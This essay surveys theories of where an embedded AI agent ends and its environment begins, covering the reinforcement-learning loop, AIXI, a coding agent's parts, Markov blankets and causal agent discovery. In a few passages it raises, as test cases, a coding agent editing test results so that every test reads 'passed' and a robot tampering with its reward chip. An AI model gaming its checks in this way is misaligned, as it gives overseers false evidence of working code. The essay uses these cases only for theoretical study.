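# Where an embedded AI agent ends and its environment begins

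## The agent–environment split and why embedding puts it in question

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, called its environment, and uses it to choose actions. Textbooks and theorems usually define the agent and the environment separately, then list the signals that pass between them. Real AI systems are harder to separate from their environments. A chatbot or a robot controller is a program running on computers that are in the same world as the people, files and machines the program affects. Such a system is an *embedded agent*, meaning that it is made of parts of the world it acts on, it is smaller than that world, and the world can change it. The *boundary* of an agent is whatever separates what counts as the agent from what counts as its environment. For an embedded agent, theorists have to either specify where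 the boundary falls or explain why none is needed.

### The standard loop

The usual way of separating agent from environment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto lay it out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, along with a new state $S_{t+1}$, and it picks again. The rule by which it picks is its *policy*. Its aim is to gather as much reward as possible over the long run, which may mean giving some up now. As for the environment, one function describes it completely:

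$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

This is the probability that the next state will be $s'$ and the reward $r$, given that the state is now $s$ and the agent does $a$. Often the agent sees only part of the state, and theorists call what it sees an *observation*.

Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of its environment. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, so the boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not the limit of its knowledge. A person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. They also ask where the line should go when someone drives a car. The driver's actions could be defined as movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Sutton and Barto ask whether one of these is the right place for the line or whether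 the choice is free.

Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward in the environment, even if it runs on a chip inside a robot's own body, because the reward defines the task and so must be something the agent cannot change at will. This is a sensible convention for stating problems, but drawing the chip outside the agent in a diagram does not stop a capable robot from tampering with it.

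So the loop rests on three strong assumptions. First, the designer lists the possible actions and observations in advance, and nothing passes between the agent and the environment by any other route. Second, the environment cannot overwrite the agent's policy. The agent may learn from its observations, but only by its own learning rule, which no outside event can replace or switch off. Third, the agent receives exactly the reward that the function $p$ specifies.

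One of the textbook's examples shows how much this assumes. A robot that collects empty cans runs on a rechargeable battery. If the battery goes flat, someone rescues the robot, the agent receives a reward of −3, and the next step begins with a high charge. The same battery presumably powers the computer on which the agent runs. In the model, however, a flat battery only gives the agent a negative reward, and the agent is exactly the same after the shutdown as before it.

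Systems depart from this picture to different degrees. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent sensitive to a part of the world if that part can change how the agent's sensors, policy or actuators work. By this definition, even a simulated learner is slightly embedded, because rewards from the simulation change the parameters of its policy. But usually nothing in the simulation can change its learning algorithm or its set of basic actions. Living things are at the other extreme, because the physical world can rearrange any part of them.

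### AIXI, the ideal agent outside the world

Push the loop to its limit and the result is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Shorter programs get more weight. As observations and rewards come in, AIXI drops the programs that would have produced something else, and it plans against the weighted mixture of those that remain. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step $k$ like this:

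$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $U$, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that, given the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$, would output exactly these observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima extend to a final step $m$, with the sums averaging over what the environment might send back and the maxima selecting the best action at each step.

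*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward across all computable environments under this weighting, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it, and Hutter, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), regards it as a formal definition more than an algorithm.

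The uncomputability has a consequence that matters more here than the lack of a working program. Every environment on AIXI's list is computable and AIXI is not, so no environment on the list contains AIXI. The agent can consider any computable world whatever except one with itself in it. Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point to the same trouble with neighbours: if a second AIXI lives in the environment, then the true environment is missing from the first one's list, and the proofs of good performance no longer apply. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, because it treats its policy as fixed and safe from anything that happens in the environment. (Researchers have since built variants of AIXI that model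 themselves.)

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game and nothing in it can alter his brain. Alexei is a *dualistic agent*, one that is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Many authors call such an agent "Cartesian".

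Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and most of what Alexei could rely on goes.

Alexei's environment is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels, so he can compare the results of different presses and choose the best. Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world she is part of. If she understands herself well enough to be certain that she will do *A*, the probability that she does anything else is zero. If she then uses conditional probability to work out what would follow from doing *B*, she has to divide zero by zero, which is undefined.

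A separate problem is that an embedded agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of the whole. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this limit, with an embedded agent's capacity capped by the number of internal states it can have. An agent with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ such states, however large the world is. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of complete hypotheses and discards those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis that is true.

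Emmy is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can improve herself, damage herself, or change her own goals by accident. She may start a process to handle some subgoal and find it working against her. And because the world is so much bigger than she is, it may contain copies of her. Demski and Garrabrant say that if two Emmys run the same source code and have had the same experiences, whether Emmy decides for one robot or both depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". They raise the point in passing, but it shows that the boundary can affect behavior, since two agents with identical code and evidence could act differently if they drew it differently.

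The dualistic picture is still useful for some agents. A chess program can safely treat the board as a separate world, because no legal move can tamper with the program's memory. The picture starts to fail when an agent's actions can alter what makes it the agent it is, such as its memory.

### A coding agent, part by part

Systems that write software are already in that position. A typical *coding agent* is built around a language model, whose *weights* are numbers set during training that stay fixed while it works. The model reads from a *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. The agent has a terminal for running commands and a notes file that it writes and later rereads. A user tells it what to do. During training, a set of tests determined its reward.

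An ordinary program, the harness, connects these. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It turns the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message for the user or with a request to run something, such as a command that lists files. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message for the user. When the text grows too long for the window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The notes file is another way to work around this limit. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a memory tool that lets the model write material to files so that it can learn from one session to the next.

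The standard agent–environment loop fits training well enough. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) treats the model's tool calls as actions and the tools' responses as observations. In what it describes as the standard recipe, the reward is 1 if the finished code passes every one of a set of hidden tests and 0 if it fails any. After training this way, a model solved 34.63% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, in one attempt, up from 26.00%. The loop places the tests outside the agent, yet training used their results to change the agent's weights, which are about as internal to it as anything is.

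It is unclear which of these parts make up the coding agent. The same weights may be serving thousands of other users at the same time, though they look like the obvious core. The context window belongs to this one job, but the user types into it and the harness deletes from it. The notes file holds what the agent has learned about the project, but anyone with access to the folder can edit it. The agent acts through the terminal, which may also give it access to the machine that stores the notes, the harness and some of the tests.

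Builders of these systems do not agree on what "agent" means either. Bolin uses it for the harness, the part that calls the model. *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the "brain" (the model and its harness), the "hands" (the tools and the enclosed workspace where code runs) and the session log, so that engineers can replace any of them without disturbing the rest. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the documentation for the same product, includes the tools in the agent, along with the model, its standing instructions and some add-ons, and defines the environment as the place where it all runs. Read strictly, Sutton and Barto's rule would leave very little inside the agent, since the model has absolute control over the text it emits and hardly anything else.

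Philosophers have proposed further candidates for what counts as the agent. David Chalmers, in the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, had already asked which lines of a simple learning program are the agent and which are the environment, and doubted that there was always a clear answer. The lack of a settled boundary need not trouble an engineer who needs names for replaceable components, but it makes it hard to say whether an agent that edited its notes file has modified itself.

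### Independence, intervention and description length

Attempts to do better than usage draw on a few technical ideas. Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are *conditionally independent* given a third, $Z$, if for anyone who already knows $Z$, learning $X$ adds nothing about $Y$:

$$P(X, Y \mid Z) = P(X \mid Z)\, P(Y \mid Z)$$

The standard loop already uses the idea. Given the present state and action, what happens next does not depend on anything earlier.

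A *causal graph* shows variables as points and draws an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A small one for the coding agent's training runs from the code it writes, to the test results, to the reward. The graph implies a conditional independence, because once someone knows the test results, the reward carries no further news about the code. But it says more than that, since it also predicts the effect of an *intervention*. To intervene is to set a variable from outside the model, cutting the arrows that lead into it, or to change the rule by which it responds to its causes. Suppose somebody edits the results file so that every test reads "passed". Normally a pass is evidence of good code. After the edit it is evidence of nothing, which in the notation for interventions is

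$$P(\text{good code} \mid do(\text{pass})) = P(\text{good code})$$

The downstream reward still goes up. Correlations alone cannot distinguish the two situations. Interventions require someone outside the model to make them. This is no problem for a researcher studying the coding agent, but it is more of a problem for Emmy when she thinks about herself.

The *description length* of a hypothesis, a measure of its simplicity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces what the hypothesis predicts. AIXI turns length into probability by giving each program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1024 of the rival's weight. Description length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant, because a program of fixed size can translate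 one language into another. Genewein and colleagues caution that the choice of language may still matter in practice.

### Five answers and three tests

Researchers have given five accounts of the boundary. One looks for a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. A causal account uses interventions to identify agents, which it defines as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. Defenders of the extended mind count a thing as part of an agent if it functions as part of a mind, wherever it is, so even a notes file might qualify. Another account puts the boundary in the agent's own hypothesis about the world, as a *bridge rule* that states how its observations and actions correspond to physical states. The fifth treats the boundary as a choice of description. *On Value Functions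 and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives this view some support by showing that basic quantities in reinforcement learning change when a preprocessing step moves across the boundary.

Three practical questions test these accounts. If the coding agent raises its reward by changing the tests instead of fixing the code, has it tampered with the world or with itself? Can an agent represent itself, including the hardware that runs it, as one part of the world? How can people specify limits on what an AI may influence without first saying where the AI ends?

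## The boundary as a statistical screen: Markov blankets

One way to find an agent's boundary is to look for the place through which all its information about the world must pass. A Markov blanket is meant to be that place, a statistical screen between the agent and its environment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the concept in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with large networks of probabilities.

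Three variables are enough to show how it works. An outside bit $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensor $S$ copies $X$, and a memory $M$ copies the sensor, each correctly with probability 0.9. If $X$ is 1, the memory ends up as 1 either because both copies are right or because both are wrong:

$$P(M{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If $X$ is 0, the memory ends up as 1 only if exactly one copy goes wrong, which has probability 0.18. Anyone who reads the memory therefore learns something about $X$. Their *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other, is about 0.32 bits. But if someone already knows that the sensor reads 1, the memory is 1 with probability 0.9 whatever $X$ was, because the second copying step uses only the sensor. The mutual information between $M$ and $X$, given $S$, is therefore zero,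 and the sensor is a Markov blanket between them.

In a larger causal graph, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. These other causes (the "co-parents") are included because knowing a shared effect can make its causes informative about each other. Suppose one of the coding agent's tests fails, which could be due to faulty code or a dead network connection. The code and the network are unrelated, but once we know that the test failed, learning that the network was down makes faulty code less likely. Screening the code off from everything else therefore requires knowing the state of the network as well as the test result.

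### Friston's partition

The neuroscientist Karl Friston turned this tool into a theory of what separates a living thing from its surroundings. He sorts the states of the world into four groups. *Internal* states are inside the system and *external* states are outside it. The blanket lies between them and has two parts. *Sensory* states affect the inside, but internal states do not affect them directly. *Active* states affect the outside, but external states do not affect them directly. For the coding agent, one might count the model's weights and intermediate calculations as internal, the text in its context window as sensory, the text it emits as active, and the user, the terminal and the tests as external.

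Friston builds this partition into the free-energy principle, a mathematical framework for systems that hold together over time. Possati (2026) summarizes the argument in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*. If a system has a Markov blanket, and we can describe it as if it had a probabilistic model of the causes of its sensory states, then we can rewrite its equations of motion, up to one extra term, as a descent on variational free energy. Free energy is an upper bound on how improbable the sensory states are under the model. So the system behaves as though it were guessing at the causes of its sensations and acting to make those sensations less surprising. Possati stresses the "as though", because the principle redescribes the physics without adding a new force.

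The best case for the blanket does not depend on free energy. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that engineers and physicists already assume something like it. An engineer who lists a component's inputs and outputs assumes that nothing else gets through, as does a physicist who tracks what flows across the surface of a volume. The statistics of the blanket are enough to calculate the probability of each action given the observations so far, which is the agent's policy. The standard loop of reinforcement learning is then a special case. It also follows that replacing the interior with different machinery that produced the same behavior at the blanket would change nothing outside. The method applies to a cell as well as to a robot, even though no one has specified the cell's inputs. If the method works, the boundary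 can be discovered, and the designer's diagram of it may be wrong.

If the notes file is inside the coding agent, the text now in the context window does not screen the notes off from the user, since the notes may record what the user asked for last week. Beck and Ramstead therefore apply the independence condition to whole histories, so that the inside's history and the outside's history are independent given the blanket's full history. They warn that a system with this structure will not usually show the same independence in its long-run distribution of states, which is where earlier methods looked for it. The result also needs each blanket variable to respond directly to only one side, as in Friston's division. If both sides drove a variable directly, it would be a common effect, like the failed test, and learning its history would make the two sides dependent.

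### Critch's leaky boundary

Real boundaries leak. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives the example of a virus, which gets into a person without going through the senses in any useful way. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, therefore replaces the perfect blanket with an approximate one and measures how much leaks through.

Critch's subject is living systems, which he defines by four conditions. A living system is part of the world. It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, the *viscera*, from everything else. The boundary has an *active* part, which the viscera mostly control and which carries influence outward, and a *passive* part, which the environment mostly controls and which carries influence inward. Finally, the boundary and the viscera together make decisions that keep all four conditions true. At each time step $t$ the complete state of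 the world splits, with nothing lost or counted twice, into viscera $V_t$, active boundary $A_t$, passive boundary $P_t$ and environment $E_t$. Two quantities then measure the leaks:

$$\text{Infil}(\phi) := \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; \text{Mut}_{W^\omega \sim \phi}\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid (V_t, A_t, P_t)\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil}(\phi) := \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; \text{Mut}_{W^\omega \sim \phi}\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid (A_t, P_t, E_t)\big)$$

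Here $\phi$ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, $W^\omega$. Mut is the mutual information between the two items separated by the semicolon, conditional on what follows the bar. Agg combines the values from all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. *Infiltration* is information that reaches the inside from outside without passing through the sensory channel. *Exfiltration* is information that reaches the outside from inside without passing through the output channel. For example, an engineer causes exfiltration by reading the model's internal calculations directly instead of waiting for its output.

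Suppose that at every step the environment tosses a fair coin and the result goes straight into memory without showing on the passive boundary. Someone who knows only $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$ can't predict the next memory bit better than chance, while someone who also knows $E_t$ can predict it with certainty. The difference is one bit at every step, so infiltration is one bit. If the written bit is wrong a tenth of the time, infiltration drops to about 0.53 bits. If the coin shows on a sensor first and the memory copies only the sensor, infiltration is zero, because $P_t$ already contains what the memory will store. Old memories don't add to infiltration, since the formula takes the present viscera as known.

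Infiltration also measures how far a system is from the dualistic picture. Critch defines a decision rule as a function that takes the viscera and the boundary and returns probabilities for their next state, except for the passive part of the boundary, which the environment determines. Any such rule ignores direct influence from outside, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch suggests measuring a rule's error with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. If error is the average of this divergence, the best possible rule has an error at each step equal to the mutual information in the first formula. The agent in Sutton and Barto's loop has zero infiltration by assumption.

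The measure alone does not determine a boundary, because an empty system leaks nothing, and neither does the whole world taken as one system. The choice of boundary therefore depends in good part on Critch's fourth condition, which concerns self-perpetuating decisions. He does not use Friston's free energy for this, partly because he thinks many organisms settle for good enough instead of minimizing anything, and partly because he thinks organisms last by continuing to function as decision-makers, not by avoiding surprise.

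Bits are also a poor guide to how much a leak matters. In the training recipe described earlier, the hidden tests return a single pass or fail. That is at most one bit per attempt, yet it helps decide how the agent's weights will change. A colleague who pastes ten pages of irrelevant text into the notes file may cause far more infiltration to far less effect. (If the notes file belongs to the passive boundary, of course, the colleague causes none, and the agent has merely seen something.)

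*The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) points out that in deterministic systems with continuous variables, conditional mutual information is either zero or infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, so copying one exactly transfers infinitely many bits. The paper proposes dividing the variables into cells and comparing relative amounts, but the number of bits then depends on the size of the cells. Digital hardware has finitely many states, so this is a bigger problem for organisms than for the coding agent.

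What seems to me the most damaging difficulty would be easy to miss in the notation. Everything depends on $\phi$.

If anyone in the company can edit the coding agent's notes file, but nobody does in any history to which $\phi$ gives weight, then infiltration through the file is zero, just as it would be if the file were locked. A security engineer would want to tell these two cases apart, which requires asking what would happen if somebody did edit the file. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) makes a related argument against Friston. An agent that wants to know what its own actions cause must represent its own boundary as well as the world, and this puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

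### Modelling tool or physical boundary

That commentary was one of 35 on *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a long critique of Friston's use of the concept by Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022). They distinguish two kinds of Markov blanket. A *Pearl blanket* is a feature of a statistical model, which a scientist uses to simplify an inference. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a feature of the world, such as the edge of an organism. They argue that writers on the free-energy principle treat the first kind as if it were the second, and so make claims about life and mind seem to have mathematical support that they lack.

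Pearl blankets are useful in practice. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) uses them to detect when a system's pattern of cause and effect changes, and it recovers the patterns in synthetic data and in monitoring records from real IT systems. The method does not require the computers themselves to have a blanket around them. The tests covered only linear relationships and two or three patterns, and the method worked less well close to a changeover.

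Friston's best-known demonstration, a 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", is more ambitious. Particles drift in a viscous fluid and act on each other at short range. Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, picked out the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and traced their causes, effects and co-parents to get the blanket. On a plot, the blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that this is no surprise, since the forces act only at short range and a cluster's neighbors will therefore surround it. Friston also gives no reason for counting the electrochemical forces and leaving out the mechanical ones, and he Chose the number of internal states himself.

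The last point applies to any graph. One can pick a variable, call it internal and read off its blanket, and picking another variable gives a different blanket. The blanket is the set of variables that screens off an interior someone has already chosen.

Co-parents make the problem worse, as Bruineberg and colleagues show with the knee-jerk reflex. A patient's spinal neurons can fire because the brain sends a command or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. If the command is the internal state and the firing is its effect, then the hammer is a co-parent of the firing and so is part of the patient's blanket. Moving the boundary outward doesn't solve this. If the neurons are internal and the leg's movement is the active state, somebody else could kick the leg, and that kick would have the same formal standing as the patient's own neurons.

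The graph is arguably too crude. The hammer hits a tendon, and a stretch signal from the muscle then travels to the spine, so a better graph would have a proper sensory state between the hammer and the neurons. Critch's version could accommodate this. But Bruineberg and colleagues answer that there is no natural place to stop refining, because each link in the chain is followed by another closer to the neurons, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The same problem arises in the three-variable example if we put a cable between the sensor and the memory, because the cable screens off the outside just as well as the sensor does. For the coding agent, the text in the prompt, the data packets that carry it and the voltages on a memory chip are all candidates, and which of them appears in the model depends on what the modeller measured.

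Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that defenders must either keep the blanket as a modelling tool with no metaphysical consequences or add premises about which models are true of the world, in which case their conclusions rest mostly on those premises. Several commentators resisted this choice. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that arguing from the tool to the physical boundary is dangerous, but see a continuum between the two readings where Bruineberg and colleagues draw a sharp line. Others thought the critique too gentle. According to *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), Friston blankets fail to do what their proponents want even as a theoretical construct. *There is no "inference within a model"* adds that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether minds extend beyond the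 body, a debate in which philosophers have used blankets on both sides.

A defender could also say that a theory of agents need not give a single boundary, and that a cell, an organ and a whole animal may each have a real one. That seems right, but then we need something other than the blanket to identify which of these boundaries is the agent's.

### An agent that moves

Sam Eisenstat raised a different objection, which Abram Demski has set out. Suppose each variable in a model of the world describes the physical state of one small region of space at one time. A rock that stays put is easy to enclose, since we can draw the blanket around the regions it occupies. The same goes for anything that moves along a path we can predict. But a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it sees. A set of regions that covers only the left-hand path misses the grasshopper whenever it goes right,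 and a set that covers both paths always includes a lot of empty air. So no fixed set of variables contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else, and this is also true of nearly everything we would call an agent.

A blanket is defined by probabilities before anyone knows the values of the variables, so we can't wait to see which way the grasshopper goes and then draw the blanket. Once we know every value, no variable gives us any further information about another, and every set of variables is trivially a blanket. We could instead build the model with one variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but that works only because we have already identified the grasshopper, which is what we wanted the blanket to do.

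Software has the same problem. Successive calls to the coding agent's model may run on different machines, depending on how busy each one is, so no fixed list of memory cells contains the agent.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument defines blankets too narrowly. A blanket can be any quantity calculated from the state of the world, not only a set of points in the original graph. For example, it could be the temperature of the grasshopper's surface and the light falling on it, wherever that surface is. Critch's definition already allows for this, because it treats the boundary as a function of the entire world state. Wentworth granted that the simplest version of the blanket account is still missing something related to the agent's location. Demski was persuaded and withdrew the objection, acknowledging that it had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must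 fit neatly onto a causal model. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* then dropped its summary of the objection from the main text.

The reply has a drawback, which Demski also pointed out. In the original graph, arrows run from causes to effects, so we can distinguish what goes into an agent from what comes out. A quantity like "the light on the grasshopper's surface, wherever it is" is not a node in that graph, so it has no arrows. We know that it makes two things independent, but not what would happen if someone changed it, so it is hard to say which part of the blanket is perception and which is action. One might recover the arrows by building a coarser causal model on top of the physical one, where changes made in one model correspond to changes made in the other. But that requires knowledge about interventions, which statistical independence alone does not provide.

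### Finding moving blankets

In the same discussion, Beck said that blankets have always been able to move, even though most published examples keep them still. He concluded that once blankets can move, every variable has one, so having a blanket cannot be what makes something an object. He instead defines an object by how its blanket behaves.

His paper with Ramstead turns this into an algorithm. It receives measurements of many small elements over time, and gives each element a label at each moment: environment, blanket or interior. An element may change its label, but it cannot go from environment to interior without passing through the blanket. Behind the elements are three groups of hidden summary variables, $s$ for the environment, $b$ for the blanket and $z$ for the interior, which change from one step to the next according to a matrix:

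$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix}$$

The two zeros prevent the environment and the interior from affecting each other directly. The number of possible blankets is enormous, so Beck and Ramstead prefer the labelling that gives the simplest account of the whole system. Their algorithm estimates the labels, the hidden variables and the parameters in turn. Beck and Ramstead ran each test at least ten times and reported the run that scored best.

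The first test was a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and knocks one out at the other end. An older method, with a fixed blanket, always found one object centered on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, so the blanket existed only at the instant of a collision. The second most common result labelled the still balls as the blanket, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead note that people also see the toy in both ways, but the two labellings put the boundary in different places.

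The second test addressed a standard objection to Markov blankets, that they cannot describe a flame because its material keeps changing. After training on 200 simulated flames moving along a fuse, the algorithm labelled the burning region as the object and its front and back edges as the blanket. The labels moved with the fire, which is an advance over fixed blankets. Some runs instead labelled the burned-out part of the fuse as the object, though these scored worse. Oddly, the variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment.

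The other two results are stranger. The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system in which a single point circles one region for a while and then switches to another. The algorithm labeled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "blanket" on the way between them. These labels are a reasonable way to mark phases of motion, but they have little to do with one thing being inside another. In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, the algorithm could use up to eleven objects and found five. Two of them, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus, are the same nucleus at different times. An account of agents should presumably count them as one thing that changed.

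None of the four systems contained anything that chooses where to go based on what it senses, so the grasshopper case remains untested. Beck and Ramstead also acknowledge that they had to add a preference for simple descriptions to the free-energy principle to get a unique answer. They claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that the labels have metaphysical significance. This is close to what Bruineberg and colleagues predicted, since the added preference selects the answer.

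Possati, who is interested in product design, thinks simplicity is sometimes the wrong premise to add, because the most natural boundary in the data may not be the one that makes a cup work as a cup. He therefore modifies the algorithm to weigh fit to the data against a list of things the object has to do. In his simulations, when the data were weak, these requirements became the main influence on which kind of boundary the algorithm chose. In the limiting case where the data carry no information, the requirements alone determine the choice.

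## The boundary as found by intervention: causal models of agents

Statistics alone can't distinguish a locked notes file from an unlocked one that nobody happens to edit, but an experimenter can try to edit the file and see what the coding agent does next. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments of this kind to define agency. It proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A profit-maximizing firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe doesn't fit, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

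Psychologists use a similar test on animals. They call behavior goal-directed if the animal changes it when the action stops leading to the same outcome, or when the animal wants the outcome less (*Navigation through the complex world*, 2023). In the classic experiment, an animal learns to act for food, and the experimenters then pair the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. The animal then stops the action if it was goal-directed but continues if it was habitual. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes the same experiment for language-model agents. Kenton and colleagues put the idea into causal graphs, so that an experimenter can identify which variables are decisions and what those decisions are for.

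### Rules as variables

An ordinary causal graph has variables for what happens, such as where a mouse goes and whether it finds cheese. Kenton and colleagues call these *object-level* variables. They add a *mechanism variable* for each one, which represents how that object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism behind the mouse's position might be how slippery the floor is. The mechanism behind the mouse's decision is its decision rule, or policy.

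Arrows can also run from one mechanism to another, and these arrows reveal agents. Researchers who build causal models usually assume there are none. The law relating altitude to air temperature, for example, stays the same whatever happens to other laws. But a decision rule may change when the rules governing its consequences change.

The added variables allow two kinds of intervention. Pushing the mouse left once sets an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Permanently icing the floor changes a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining many rounds of the same game, where the experimenter makes the change in every round, waits until the mouse has finished learning, and then observes which rule it has settled on.

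### The mouse on the ice

Their main example has three squares in a row, with the mouse in the middle. It decides to go left or right ($D$). Because of some ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side, which gives its position ($X$). The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it goes right, its chance of cheese is

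$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Going left gives the mouse the remaining 0.30, so it should go right. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese, so that $q = 0.1$, and the mouse finds out. Going right then yields 0.30 and going left yields 0.70, so the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that $p = 0.25$, since aiming left is then the best way to end up on the right. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, going right yields 0.70 and the mouse still goes right. An experimenter who only changed the two together would conclude that the mouse was indifferent to both.

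The mouse's rule depends on the ice and on the location of the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To show this, the experimenter can make whether the mouse gets cheese independent of where it ends up, for instance by handing out cheese at random. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

Kenton and colleagues use this kind of cut to define a *terminal edge*. Take an arrow from the mechanism of some variable $W$ to the mechanism of another variable $V$. It is terminal if it meets two conditions:

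- $V$'s rule still responds to changes in $W$'s rule after the experimenter has stopped $W$ from affecting anything further.
- $V$'s rule no longer responds once the experimenter has stopped $V$ from affecting anything.

If an arrow remains after the cut after $W$, then $W$ matters for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. $V$'s rule was adapting because of $V$'s consequences if the arrow disappears with the cut after $V$. The arrow from the cheese rule to the mouse's decision rule passes both tests, but the arrow from the ice does not remain after the cut after $W$.

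### From experiments to a marked graph

Two algorithms turn the results of such experiments into a diagram showing which agent makes which decision. The first takes each ordered pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, varies the first member of the pair and checks whether the second responds. If it responds under any setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first member to the second. After doing this for both object-level variables and mechanisms, it makes the cuts to determine which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

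The other algorithm takes the result as input. It marks $V$ as a decision and $W$ as a utility wherever a terminal edge runs from $W$'s mechanism to $V$'s. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through others, belong to one agent, and every other variable is chance. For the mouse, $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is chance. Game theorists normally draw this kind of diagram from assumptions. Kenton and colleagues can check such assumptions, and they found a published safety analysis of a recommender system whose conclusion depended on how one read its diagram.

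The resulting boundary is unusual because the algorithm groups the mouse's decision with getting the cheese, even though the cheese is not part of the mouse. The algorithm identifies what an agent chooses and why, but not which physical parts make the choice.

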